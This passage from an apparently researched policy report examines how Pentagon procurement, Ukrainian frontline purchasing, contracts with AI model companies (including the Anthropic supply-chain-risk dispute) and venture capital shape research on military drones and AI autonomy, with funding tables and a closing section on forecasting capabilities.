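A company that would otherwise lose has a good reason to add autonomy, but one that expects to finish near the top may do better to save the $200. The incentive weakens as the drone's price falls. At the programme's eventual target of about $3,000, a 15 percent margin is $450, and the $200 feature would take almost half of it. These figures exclude the cost of writing the software, which a company pays once, so autonomy is more attractive for large orders than for small ones.

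*Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation* (Jeffrey Clemens and Parker Rogers, 2020) suggests that purchasing terms of this kind affect what inventors work on. It compares American patents for artificial limbs from the Civil War and the First World War. Both wars created a sudden government demand for limbs, but the government paid low, fixed prices in the Civil War and was less strict about cost in its First World War contracts.

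Clemens and Rogers read about 1,200 patents and recorded what each inventor emphasised, such as cheaper manufacture, comfort or appearance. They trained a program on those judgements and applied it to a century of medical and mechanical patents, so they could compare artificial limbs with other devices over the same years. Patents for limbs rose sharply in both wars. Inventors turned broadly towards cutting costs only in the Civil War, but in each war they favoured the aspects of quality that buyers then cared about. Demand increased the amount of invention, and the terms of purchase influenced its direction.

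The two wars were half a century apart and differed in many other ways, and a patent records what the inventor chose to stress, which may not be what made the limb good. Still, the parallel with attack drones is close. The Pentagon pays a low fixed price and intends to lower it further, so if the Civil War result holds, companies will put a lot of work into cheaper motors, frames and assembly. The ranking instead encourages them to improve quality, because a better drone wins a larger order. It will encourage work on autonomy only to the extent that the tests reward autonomy, as they began to do in the second round.

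### Ukraine's seven hundred buyers

Ukraine gives companies a different kind of demand signal. *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on more than 50 interviews in 2024 and 2025, describes how almost 700 Ukrainian frontline units can buy drones directly from companies. The defence ministry tests and approves products, and units then buy the ones they prefer with money from the state budget or local governments. American units have budgets for pay and operations but not for buying weapons.

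This partly removes the problem of the single buyer. A Ukrainian company that fails to persuade one brigade can try the next, and it doesn't have to guess how a central office will score a test. Units describe problems to engineers, often through personal contacts, instead of specifying a product. They might report, for example, that a jammer cuts the link near the target. No unit has to publish how important autonomy is, because pilots who keep losing drones to jamming will buy ones that can finish the attack alone.

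Companies bear the early risk in both Ukraine and the United States. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms pay for development up to a working prototype, and the military gets involved only after that. They can accept this because the market is large and responds quickly. Commercial technology, mostly unmanned systems, accounted for nearly a third of Ukraine's weapons spending. An American company that loses a Gauntlet waits about six months for another chance, and the Pentagon orders fewer drones across the programme than Ukraine makes in a month.

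Letting every unit choose its own drones has drawbacks that an army at peace would notice more. Each additional model needs its own training, manuals and spare parts. Leo Burkardt, an Army officer who helps run the American tests, gave this burden as the reason for limiting each mission to a few winners, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. Small orders from many units also give a company less reason to build a large factory than one order for 8,000 drones does. And a unit in peacetime can't see which drones fail in combat, so it would base its preferences on exercises much like the Gauntlets.

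Neros, Ukrainian Defense Drones and Skycutter's partner all revised their designs for Ukrainian forces before the Pentagon tested them. Part of the research behind the winning American entries was therefore done to meet the demands of Ukrainian units, and the Pentagon's contests then selected among the resulting designs.

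## The Pentagon and the makers of general-purpose AI models

The makers of small attack drones have few American customers besides the Pentagon. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, by contrast, sell general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and plan, to companies and individuals around the world. The US military supplies very little of their income, so if it can steer their research, it probably does so by some means other than the size of its orders.

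### Four agreements with a $200 million ceiling

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI a month later. Each was worth up to $200 million and called for prototypes for both warfighting and administration. CDAO (2025) announced that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question, but did not list the tasks. OpenAI's examples for its own agreement included helping military families get health care, making sense of purchasing data and defending networks.

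The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but the Pentagon obligated just under $8 million, or 1 percent of that total. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists $1,999,998 obligated to each of the three companies that signed in July, with xAI's award apparently under the name AIQ Phase LLC. OpenAI's June notice lists the same amount.

HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a copy of the federal contract record, shows that by the end of March 2026, nine months later, the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year and raised its recorded value by one dollar. The company may have received even less, because obligated money has not necessarily been paid.

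Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) compared the awards with OpenAI's revenue, then $10 billion a year. At that rate OpenAI earned $2 million in under two hours. Even the full $200 million, spread over two years, would have added only $100 million a year, or 1 percent of its revenue. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was on track for at least $18 billion in 2026, of which $100 million would be about 0.6 percent.

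Other federal deals suggest that the companies were not seeking the revenue itself. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, announced access to Anthropic's model, Claude, for $1 (GSA, 2025). A month later, it priced xAI's model, Grok, at 42 cents per agency (GSA, 2025). The companies may have hoped that officials would get used to their products and buy more later, or that government use would reassure other customers. OpenAI and xAI used their Pentagon awards to launch units that sell to governments.

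### Spoken orders for groups of drones

In January 2026 the Pentagon made a more specific request when DIU (2026) announced a prize challenge for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". This software would turn a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles from different makers. DIU ran the challenge with the Navy and DAWG, the office that had taken over Replicator. The organisers offered up to $100 million, fifty times what the Pentagon had obligated to any one company under the 2025 agreements, though they expected to make several awards.

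An officer might tell the system to watch a harbour entrance until dawn and keep out of sight of the town. A language model could turn that order into a place, an end time and an area to avoid. Planning software would then assign two boats and a drone and choose their routes, and each vehicle's software would steer it. The model companies can contribute most to the first step, because their models already handle ordinary language. The later steps depend on knowledge of the vehicles, which defence contractors are more likely to have.

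Companies had twelve days to apply. Officials would pick entrants before the first phase, drop any that failed a phase, and move successful ones straight to follow-on contracts. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg report, describes five phases that start with a translation problem in software alone and go on to live vehicles. Later phases include "target-related awareness and sharing" and, finally, "launch to termination", which was meant to produce something close to a weapon.

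The model companies had different roles in the drone swarm trial. SpaceX and xAI entered together, and The Decoder reports that xAI worked on the whole project. OpenAI was a partner in two of the successful bids, one of them led by Applied Intuition, which makes autonomous vehicles. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's technology would only translate commands and would not operate the swarm or choose targets. The data-software company Palantir also won a place.

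Google won a place too but withdrew on 11 February. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints another Bloomberg report, says the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. Some employees working on the bid were disappointed, but hundreds of the company's AI researchers had objected to classified military work in general.

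Anthropic applied and lost, and Bloomberg could not establish why. It had proposed using Claude to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet, with people able to monitor the system and stop it. It also offered a joint research programme with the Pentagon on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely.

The organisers planned a six-month contest. Ten months after the launch, Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that the programme had advanced and that officials would publish results when it ended. Until they do, outsiders cannot compare the entries or tell whether spoken orders work better than menus on a screen. The twelve-day window suggests that entrants offered models they already had.

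### Anthropic's two limits

While officials were judging the drone bids, Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about contract terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

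Anthropic's executives said they supported extensive lawful use of AI in combat, with those two exceptions. The company also argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, which is an ordinary reason for a manufacturer not to sell its product for that use.

The Pentagon argued that it needed control because a model's maker can change how the model behaves, and an officer who has built a plan around it needs to know that it will not refuse a lawful request. Officials also disliked how Anthropic argued its side. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), they thought Amodei's public statement was partly meant for engineers at rival companies and could make those companies harder to work with.

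In response, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon cancelled its agreement with the company, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers from hostile countries. In its broadest form, Hegseth's order barred every defence contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

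Anthropic (2026) explained in its court brief that Hegseth had used two separate laws, which is why the company sued in two places.

| | Washington, DC | California |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Exclusion under a 2018 procurement security law | Designation under a separate defence law, and the wider bans |
| Early ruling | April: the judges let the exclusion continue | March: the judge suspended the designation |
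| Main ruling | 25 September: upheld, by two votes to one | 28 August: unlawful |
| Main reason | The Pentagon had enough support for its finding of risk | The government had punished a critic |

Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found little evidence for the designation, calling the government's record "slim" in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with "a genuine fear" of sabotage.

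The Washington judges gave the department more latitude. In April, they sided with the government after weighing possible financial harm to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. In September, the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic's lawyer had argued in May that a customer unhappy with a model can choose not to buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

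Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal powers. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and defence contracts, but the California court has rejected the basis for the wider ban. Anthropic said after the September decision that it was considering further review. The 180 days had run out three weeks earlier, but the Associated Press reported that Claude was still being removed, so the department evidently found it hard to replace quickly.

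### How far a small customer can set terms

A buyer that supplies less than 1 percent of a company's revenue would normally have to accept the company's terms or go elsewhere. In the firm's calculation from the first section, such a buyer controls only the terms of its own purchases, which for Anthropic were worth at most about $100 million a year. The supply-chain designation instead affected the value of Anthropic's other markets. Under the broad ban, a company that both used Claude and sold to the Pentagon had to stop doing one or the other. If customers providing 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue (an invented figure) had left for that reason, Anthropic would have lost $900 million a year, nine times the most it could expect from the agreement.

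Anthropic still refused. The Pentagon could punish the company but could not change its mind, and the courts limited the punishment. However, the Pentagon could choose among several other companies with similar products, and they accepted terms that Anthropic had refused.

| Company | Drone contest | Classified use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Applied and lost | Refused to accept all lawful uses |
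| Google | Won a place, then withdrew | Any lawful government purpose, with no veto |
| OpenAI | Partner in two successful bids | Agreed, with "human responsibility for the use of force" |
| xAI | Won a place with SpaceX | Agreed |

The companies' stated principles differ less than the outcomes suggest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agreement also reflects a ban on domestic mass surveillance, and that the company built in safeguards on its models' behavior. Under Google's contract, quoted by The Next Web, its system should not be used for such surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The disagreement is largely about who decides whether the oversight is appropriate. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that Google "can't veto usage" and called the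 wording "aspirational", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

It is hard to know whether the government's treatment of Anthropic made its rivals more willing to make deals with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its classified agreement within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, so it had probably been negotiating already. Google reached its deal in April, after seeing what could happen to a company that refused, but it had taken part in Pentagon projects before.

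An earlier study suggests that the Pentagon's approach makes defence work less attractive to AI companies. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they saw the department as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They preferred contracts that they could negotiate and that officials awarded quickly. The Pentagon's AI deals have been quick, but an "all lawful uses" clause with a three-day deadline leaves firms little to negotiate. Bowne did the research before the dispute, so it cannot show whether firms have since become more cautious.

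### What changed in the models

There is no public sign that the Pentagon has changed core training, the process that gives a model its general abilities. CDAO called its approach "commercial-first" and planned to use products already on the market. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that giving the Pentagon access to the company's models "stops short of" developing special ones for it. In addition, $2 million could have paid for only a small part of a leading model's training.

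Adaptation to government work is easier to find. Anthropic offered the Pentagon its Claude Gov models, and *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes plans to build prototypes with the department's own data. But Anthropic had been supplying federal national security users for more than a year before the award, so the agreement expanded existing work. US Cyber Command gave OpenAI a separate $3.5 million agreement for "AI platform training", which was more than the amount committed under the $200 million ceiling, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*.

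Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, as Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports. Such a change affects which requests a model refuses, so it may make the model much more useful to an officer without advancing the capabilities frontier.

The drone contest comes closest to steering autonomy research, because few civilian buyers need to command a mixed group of armed vehicles. Even there, the Pentagon seems to have brought general-purpose models into work that defence contractors were leading. It also turned down Anthropic's offer of joint research on the safety of autonomous weapons, though its own officials said they wanted clear human understanding and control of such weapons.

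The clearest effect was on terms of use. Within a few months, the Pentagon had obtained broad permission from several leading companies to use their models on classified networks, and had excluded the one that refused. Anthropic's earlier decision to loosen its terms for national security customers also suggests that government demand influences terms of use.

### Commercial demand and classified contracts

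One reason to think the Pentagon has little influence over general-purpose models is that, as Bowne notes, commercial industry funds most AI development, mainly for civilian purposes. Companies use revenue and investment to buy computing power for training, and larger training runs tend to improve a model at many tasks at once. Business customers already want models that follow long instructions, write code and operate other software. The same abilities help commanders direct drones, so the military gets them without having to ask.

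Federal spending figures support this view. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) counted 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. The Defense Department accounted for about 99 percent of the contracts' potential value of $91.8 billion. Agencies had obligated only $7.2 billion, about 0.4 percent of the $1.75 trillion they cite for worldwide AI spending in 2025 alone. The comparison is rough because the worldwide figure covers far more than models, and many of the contracts do not involve these four companies.

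Even a small share of total spending can matter for a skill that only one customer wants. Commercial customers won't pay for software that coordinates armed boats, so a modest military budget may decide whether anyone develops it. The government can also offer data. Chinese police forces influenced facial-recognition companies partly by giving them access to video, and American classified networks hold records that no company could collect. Google has not published the details of its classified contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company may use what its models encounter there to improve them.

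Secrecy is also the main objection to relying on the public figures. The $2 million obligated to Anthropic in 2025 is a poor measure of how much the military used its product. By 2026 the Pentagon and its contractors had built Claude into the department's information systems so thoroughly that officials allowed six months to remove it. Some of the money probably reached Anthropic through other contractors, and classified orders would not appear in the public record.

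The government, however, would have to spend $1.8 billion on Anthropic to provide even a tenth of the company's expected 2026 revenue. The contracts that Denford and colleagues counted total a little under $3 billion a year in obligations across all AI suppliers. Undisclosed spending of that size on one company is possible but would be hard to miss.

Cheaper forms of influence would be easier to conceal. A small team with security clearances could train an existing model further to recognise military targets, and nobody outside would see the result. Changes to core training are harder to hide because the companies sell the resulting models to the public, and millions of users would notice changes in the models' abilities.

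## Venture capital in defence autonomy

Google and OpenAI can fund research with money from a huge civilian market. A start-up that builds armed drones or robot boats usually cannot, because its main customer may take years to place a large order. Venture capital firms cover much of the cost in the meantime, investing other people's money in return for shares they hope to sell later for far more. PitchBook, which sells data on private investment, counted about $50 billion of venture investment in defence technology in 2025, some fifty times what Replicator cost over two years. If Pentagon announcements prompt such investment, a speech or a budget request can influence far more research than the government pays for. But investors may be investing before the government signals demand, or responding to wars and the AI boom.

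### Why a slow buyer is awkward for a fund

A venture fund usually lasts about ten years. Its managers raise money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families, invest it over the first few years, and have to pay out the proceeds by the end. They can rarely sell their shares in a start-up until a larger company buys it or it lists on a stock exchange. Most start-ups disappoint, so the few successes have to make up for the rest. *VCs as Transition Partners* (MacGregor and Halcrow, 2024) gives the returns that investors expect at each stage.

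| Stage | What the money pays for | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A prototype | 100 times the investment |
| Series A | Marketing, first revenue | 10 to 15 times |
| Series B | Larger production and sales | 5 to 10 times |
| Series C and later | New products and markets, acquisitions | 3 to 5 times |

Delay erodes these returns even when the company succeeds, because

*yearly return = (sale price ÷ investment)^(1 ÷ years) − 1.*

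An investor who sells a stake for ten times its purchase price after six years earns 47 percent a year. If a late army order delays the sale by three years, the annual return on the same tenfold gain falls to 29 percent.

A start-up's cash runs out well before the venture fund's term ends. MacGregor and Halcrow write that venture money may last only one or two years, while the Pentagon takes years to add a new programme to its long-term budget. People in the industry call this gap between a working prototype and a production order the "valley of death". If a company raises enough for 18 months at a time and production money arrives after five years, it has to go back to investors three times with little more than a prototype to show them. If it sells a fifth of itself each time, the earliest investors end up with about half their original share.

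Software companies have an easier time because they can sell to thousands of customers and need little machinery. *The defense tech boom has become a bubble* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes one investor who calls military sales cycles "long and lumpy" and another who points out that hardware firms have to spend heavily at the start. The second investor adds that selling can become very cheap once the military adopts a product, which is part of the attraction.

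Raymond and Berkenstock (2026) argue in *Mobilize the Modern Defense Industrial Base* that young companies need research money less than they need contingent contracts, which commit the customer to future purchases if certain conditions are met. They reason that future revenue persuades the next investors. The finding that open Air Force awards raised a firm's chance of venture investment fits this view.

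A fund also needs a buyer for its shares. *Defense Tech VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026) put such sales in defence technology at nearly $55 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure. But the largest, at about $20 billion, was Nvidia's deal for the technology of Groq, which designs AI chips, so the total is poor evidence that military orders reward investors. For venture capital as a whole, PitchBook's *Market Insights* describes record sales alongside historically low payments from funds to their backers.

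### Why the totals differ

Data companies disagree widely about how much money goes into defence start-ups, mainly because they define the category differently. *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (Ruitenberg, 2026) compares the two best-known counts, from PitchBook and CB Insights. PitchBook includes companies with mainly civilian customers if the military could also use their products, and its categories extend to chips, energy storage and biotechnology. CB Insights also includes some such dual-use companies but uses a narrower classification. Crunchbase's figures, which The Washington Times (2026) reported, cover companies that sell to the military, security agencies or the police. *Defense Investment at a Turning Point* (2025), by the consultancy Bain, covers only deals above $10 million in defence-focused companies.

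| Count | 2024 ($bn) | 2025 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, worldwide | 27.3 | 49.9 |
| CB Insights, worldwide | 7.3 | 17.9 |
| CB Insights, United States only | 5.0 | 14.2 |
| Crunchbase | — | 9.6 |
| Bain | 6.7 | — |

The $14.2 billion for American start-ups, nearly triple the year before, is one of the more conservative estimates. At the other extreme, the 2026 edition of the Ronald Reagan Institute's *NSIB Report Card*, an annual assessment of American defence innovation, gives $56 billion for 2025, or $96 billion if OpenAI is included. The Pentagon had obligated only about $2 million to OpenAI under their 2025 agreement.

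European figures are also inconsistent. Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026) reports a record that is lower than the nearly $9 billion that the German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026) gives for 2025. CB Insights counted only $2.48 billion for 2025.

### The series from 2019 to 2026

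PitchBook publishes the longest series, but it has revised its past figures. The middle column below comes from Javaheri (2025), in *Vertical Snapshot*. The last column gives PitchBook's later figures for the same years, where available.

| Year | Published in August 2025 ($bn) | Published later ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 17.9 | — |
| 2020 | 20.7 | — |
| 2021 | 50.9 | — |
| 2022 | 34.1 | — |
| 2023 | 28.1 | — |
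| 2024 | 37.9 | 27.3 |
| 2025 | 28.4 (first half) | 49.9 |
| 2026 | — | about 75 (first nine months) |

The 2026 figure is the sum of the first three quarters. Garfinkle's July article gives $19.8 billion for the first. *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports the third-quarter total, which was 117.5 percent higher than the second quarter's, so the second was about $17.4 billion. By coincidence, PitchBook's first published figure for the whole of 2024 was also $37.9 billion.

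The revision cut the 2024 total by more than a quarter, and there seems to have been another revision since. In August 2025 PitchBook put investment in the first quarter of that year at $9.3 billion, but the comparison in Garfinkle's July article puts it at about $17 billion. Unless the later figure is a mistake, investment in the first quarter of 2026 was either double that of a year earlier or only about 16 percent higher, depending on which figure is used. The 2026 total may therefore use a wider definition than the $49.9 billion total for 2025.

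The rise in deal size is easier to trust. The number of deals barely changed, from 262 in the first quarter of 2026 to 269 in the third, while the average deal grew from about $76 million to $141 million.

### How much goes to autonomy

Companies in PitchBook's autonomous systems category raised $3.7 billion in 2023, $5.3 billion in 2024 and $12.1 billion in 2025, about a quarter of that year's total. The category includes drones, robot boats and ground vehicles, as well as counter-drone systems, factory automation and firms that integrate other companies' equipment, which have the largest share. In the August 2025 edition, makers of aerial drones raised only $1.1 billion in 2024.

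PitchBook's robotics analysts, who sort the same market differently, put defence and security robotics at $8 billion in 2025, more than double the year before. Aerial systems took $6.2 billion of that, maritime systems $944 million and ground vehicles $512 million. PitchBook's defence edition had already counted $765 million for ground vehicles in the first half of the year, so the split between types of machine is only a rough estimate.

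A few companies raise much of the money. Anduril, Saronic (uncrewed boats) and Germany's Helsing (battlefield AI) raised the most among mainly military start-ups in both 2024 and 2025, according to Crunchbase figures in Ruitenberg's article. Their largest rounds in 2025 were $2.5 billion, $600 million and about $695 million respectively, together equal to nearly a third of the total for PitchBook's whole autonomy category. By July 2026 investors valued Anduril at $61 billion, double its valuation a year earlier, Shield AI at $12.7 billion and Saronic at $9.25 billion.

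Anduril did not cause the tripling in the American total, however. It raised $1.5 billion in 2024, so if CB Insights counted both of its rounds in full, funding for all other American firms rose from about $3.5 billion to $11.7 billion, slightly faster than the total.

Little of this money goes to companies at the stage when they spend mostly on research. Javaheri found that late-stage and growth companies received 87 percent of defence technology investment in 2025, and seed rounds 2 percent. Seed and early-stage rounds together came to $6.3 billion. If autonomy had the same share of those rounds as of the total, young autonomy firms received about $1.5 billion worldwide, a third of what the Pentagon later requested for collaborative autonomy. Established start-ups also do research, but Ruitenberg quotes Javaheri's advice to investors that "execution, not invention" would determine returns.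 S&P Global (2024) reported that Anduril planned to spend its 2024 round on expanding production of its weapons.

### Funding before and after the signals

The table compares PitchBook's figures on either side of four events.

| Event | Before ($bn) | After ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia invades Ukraine, February 2022 | 50.9 in 2021 | 34.1 in 2022 |
| Hicks announces Replicator, August 2023 | 28.1 in 2023 | 37.9 in 2024, later cut to 27.3 |
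| American drone directives, June and July 2025 | 18.3 in the second quarter | 11.3 in the third |
| Pentagon requests $54.6 billion, April 2026 | 19.8 in the first quarter | about 17.4 in the second, 37.9 in the third |

Investors mention the war in Ukraine more than any other event, yet venture funding for defence fell for two years after it began. Venture capital as a whole was shrinking after the boom of 2021, which probably hid any effect of the war. Bain found that space companies received most of the money in its narrower count from 2018 to 2022, so the 2021 peak was not mainly about weapons.

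Investors were moving into defence before Replicator. Three months before Hicks's speech, Sraders (2023) wrote in *VCs are betting on defense tech in 2023* that the subject kept coming up in conversations with investors, some of whom named Ukraine as the reason. In the year after the speech, funding for autonomous systems rose by $1.6 billion. Anduril's $1.5 billion round could account for nearly all of that increase, if PitchBook counted it in that category. Hicks's promise may have helped Anduril raise the money, but the company was already an established supplier with several products.

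In June 2025 President Trump signed an order to promote American drones, and in July Hegseth loosened the rules on buying them. Venture funding had already surged that spring, with Anduril's round among the largest, and it fell by more than a third in the summer. In 2026 funding dipped in the quarter of the $54.6 billion request, then more than doubled over the summer, while lawmakers were giving firms reasons to doubt that Congress would approve the money. Investors who heard the request in April may have needed a few months to close their deals. They may equally have been thinking of the war in Iran, which Garfinkle names alongside Ukraine as a cause of the boom.

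This comparison cannot show that any of the four events changed what investors did. Each overlapped with other causes, and investors often act on what they expect a government to announce.

The AI boom is the hardest of these to separate out. CB Insights found that equity funding for companies of every kind grew by 47 percent in 2025, mostly because of AI. Defence funding grew from $7.3 billion to $17.9 billion. At the general rate it would have reached $10.7 billion, so general growth explains about a third of the increase. The rest could come from military demand, Anduril's success, or AI investors looking for other places to invest. The Reagan Institute classed 82 percent of defence venture funding in 2025 as going to AI and related companies, up from 72 percent the year before. That is close to AI's 82.7 percent share of the whole US venture market in third-quarter 2026 data from NVCA,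 the American venture capital association.

### Private money and government orders

The Pentagon obligated $1.8 billion to 15 leading defence technology firms in fiscal 2023, $3.7 billion in 2024 and $4.3 billion in 2025, according to the Reagan Institute. The 2025 total was still less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract spending. SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril received 84 percent of it. The other twelve firms, including Shield AI, Saronic and the drone maker Skydio, shared about $690 million, not much more than the $600 million Saronic raised in a single funding round that year.

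The Silicon Valley Defense Group, which promotes defence start-ups, publishes a broader list that ranks 100 of them every year, and it gives a similar result. Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026) reports that federal obligations to the firms on the 2026 list rose by 22 percent, also to $4.3 billion. CB Insights' $14.2 billion for American start-ups amounts to about $3.30 of private money for every federal dollar, and PitchBook's worldwide total amounts to nearly $12. Both ratios are imprecise because the lists do not match and the federal figures probably miss subcontracts and secret work. An investment also has to last a company for some time, whereas obligations can recur every year.

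Private investment in defence technology has run ahead of government contracts, though by how much is less clear. MacGregor and Halcrow found that venture-backed companies won less than 1 percent of the value of Pentagon contracts in fiscal 2023, about the same share as in 2010. Between 2016 and 2022, investors had put $135.3 billion into defence technology, on PitchBook's broad definition, in anticipation of orders that had mostly not arrived. Since then, obligations to the 15 leading firms have more than doubled, but in 2025 they grew by 16 percent while private investment, as counted by PitchBook, grew by 83 percent.

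Some companies have raised a great deal and sold little. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril and a partner in the venture firm Founders Fund, told Garfinkle that a start-up could be spending millions of dollars a month and still not have "any production contracts", and that investors did not seem to mind. He may well be right, but as a co-founder of the market leader he has an interest in lower valuations for its rivals. As of July 2026, even Shield AI had no programme of record, meaning a Pentagon budget line dedicated to buying its products, although the Air Force had just funded its software for the drone wingmen. Private companies seldom publish their accounts, so outsiders cannot count how many are in the position Stephens described.

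An earlier report from the Silicon Valley Defense Group accused the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies of offering start-ups "lip service and door prizes", according to Defense Daily's *Lots Of Capital, Not So Much Federal Contracts For National Security Startups*. The group wants larger orders for the companies it promotes. MacGregor and Halcrow, who have worked in military purchasing and for Congress, think investors are also to blame because many fund companies without helping them find military customers.

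Ukraine's armed forces buy drones in enormous numbers, yet in July 2026 PitchBook's *Defense Tech* page described the country's defence industry as booming "without backers" and able to make far more than Ukraine could buy. This suggests that strong military demand is not enough to attract venture capital. Investors presumably also care whether a company can export, whether its factory is safe, and who might acquire the company.

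### What investors say they look at

Investors who describe their own methods usually want to attract companies or raise their next fund, so their accounts tend to make them sound careful. They are more convincing when they criticise their own market.

Some venture investors pay attention to government signals. Knobbe Martens, a law firm that advises technology companies, cites a PitchBook report that investors favour start-ups with government research awards such as SBIR. It also quotes Alexander Harstrick of J2 Ventures, who says that investors in venture funds see the Pentagon as the only organisation that has signalled it will "spend a lot more money on a lot more stuff". Such a signal helps a fund manager raise money for defence in general, but is little help in choosing between companies.

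When choosing companies, the more specialised investors look for technology with a place in the regular budget. MacGregor and Halcrow quote one who told an interviewer that years of work can come to nothing if a technology has no budget line. A budget line is a higher rung on the commitment ladder than most of the signals a young company can show.

Other investors mainly follow one another. Aidan Madigan-Curtis, a partner at the venture firm Eclipse, told Garfinkle in November 2026 that many "tourist investors" were excited by a person, a theme or who had invested in the previous round, and did little to check whether a company could sell its product. Mina Faltas, who runs Washington Harbour Partners, said that AI had driven money out of business software and into defence, robotics and energy, where some of the investors were not experts. Faltas, Stephens and several other investors sit on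 the advisory board of the Reagan Institute's report card, whose recommendations include more guaranteed purchases from the start-ups they fund.

In a 2026 survey by the venture firm Venrock, most respondents thought defence valuations were frothy, and Venrock listed too many niche start-ups "chasing limited dollars" as a risk for the year. By then private investors had funded machines that no government had ordered. The Reagan Institute's examples include Shield AI's X-BAT, an uncrewed jet that takes off and lands vertically, and Saronic's work on a large uncrewed ship for both commercial and military customers. Officials will be able to see such machines before writing requirements for them.

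## Using demand signals to forecast capabilities

An analyst who read only government documents in 2025 could have predicted most features of the attack drones that American soldiers received in 2026, but would not have predicted Shield AI's uncrewed jet, because private investors paid for it before any official asked for one. Advances at the capabilities frontier depend mainly on engineers and on how hard the problem is, while regular use depends much more on what the buyer asks for and pays for.

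### Checking a published plan against the result

Officials published detailed terms for the Drone Dominance Program in December 2025, before the first contest, so anyone can compare the plan with what happened.

| Term | Plan for the first round | Result by 25 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of machine | One-way attack drone flown by a pilot in goggles | The same |
| Price | $5,000 | At most $5,000 |
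| Winners | 12 | 11 |
| Drones ordered | 30,000 | 22,320 |
| Drones delivered | All within about five months | 13,440 after more than five months |

The plan was a good guide to the type of drone, its price and the number of suppliers. It overstated the order by about a third, though, and soldiers had received fewer than half the planned drones. Officials could set the type and price themselves, but deliveries depended on makers of motors and chips outside China. The later rounds are harder to predict because officials have already raised the final target price.

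Interfaces are fairly safe to forecast for the same reason. The Air Force requires a common interface for its drone wingmen, so suppliers will write their mission software to fit it.

Demand signals are weak evidence of whether engineers can solve a hard problem. DARPA began funding a self-driving land vehicle in 1983, but none crossed a desert without help until 2005. A request is some evidence that officials think industry can meet it, but Congress set the deadline for its unmanned ground vehicle goal far too early. For a capability nobody has yet demonstrated, the state of the research is a better guide than the size of the budget.

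### How long the cases took

The table counts months from the first clear signal in each case. The first demonstration roughly marks the frontier, and delivery in quantity roughly marks regular use. For cases still open, the count runs to December 2026.

| Case | First signal | Months to first demonstration | Months to delivery in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving military vehicles | Congress sets its goal, October 2000 | 60 (second desert race) | None by the 2015 target date (about 180) |
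| Learned software flying a fighter | DARPA announces ACE, May 2019 | 15 in simulation, 52 in the air | None after 91 |
| Drone wingmen | Kendall's figure of 1,000, March 2023 | 29 (first flight) | None after 45 |
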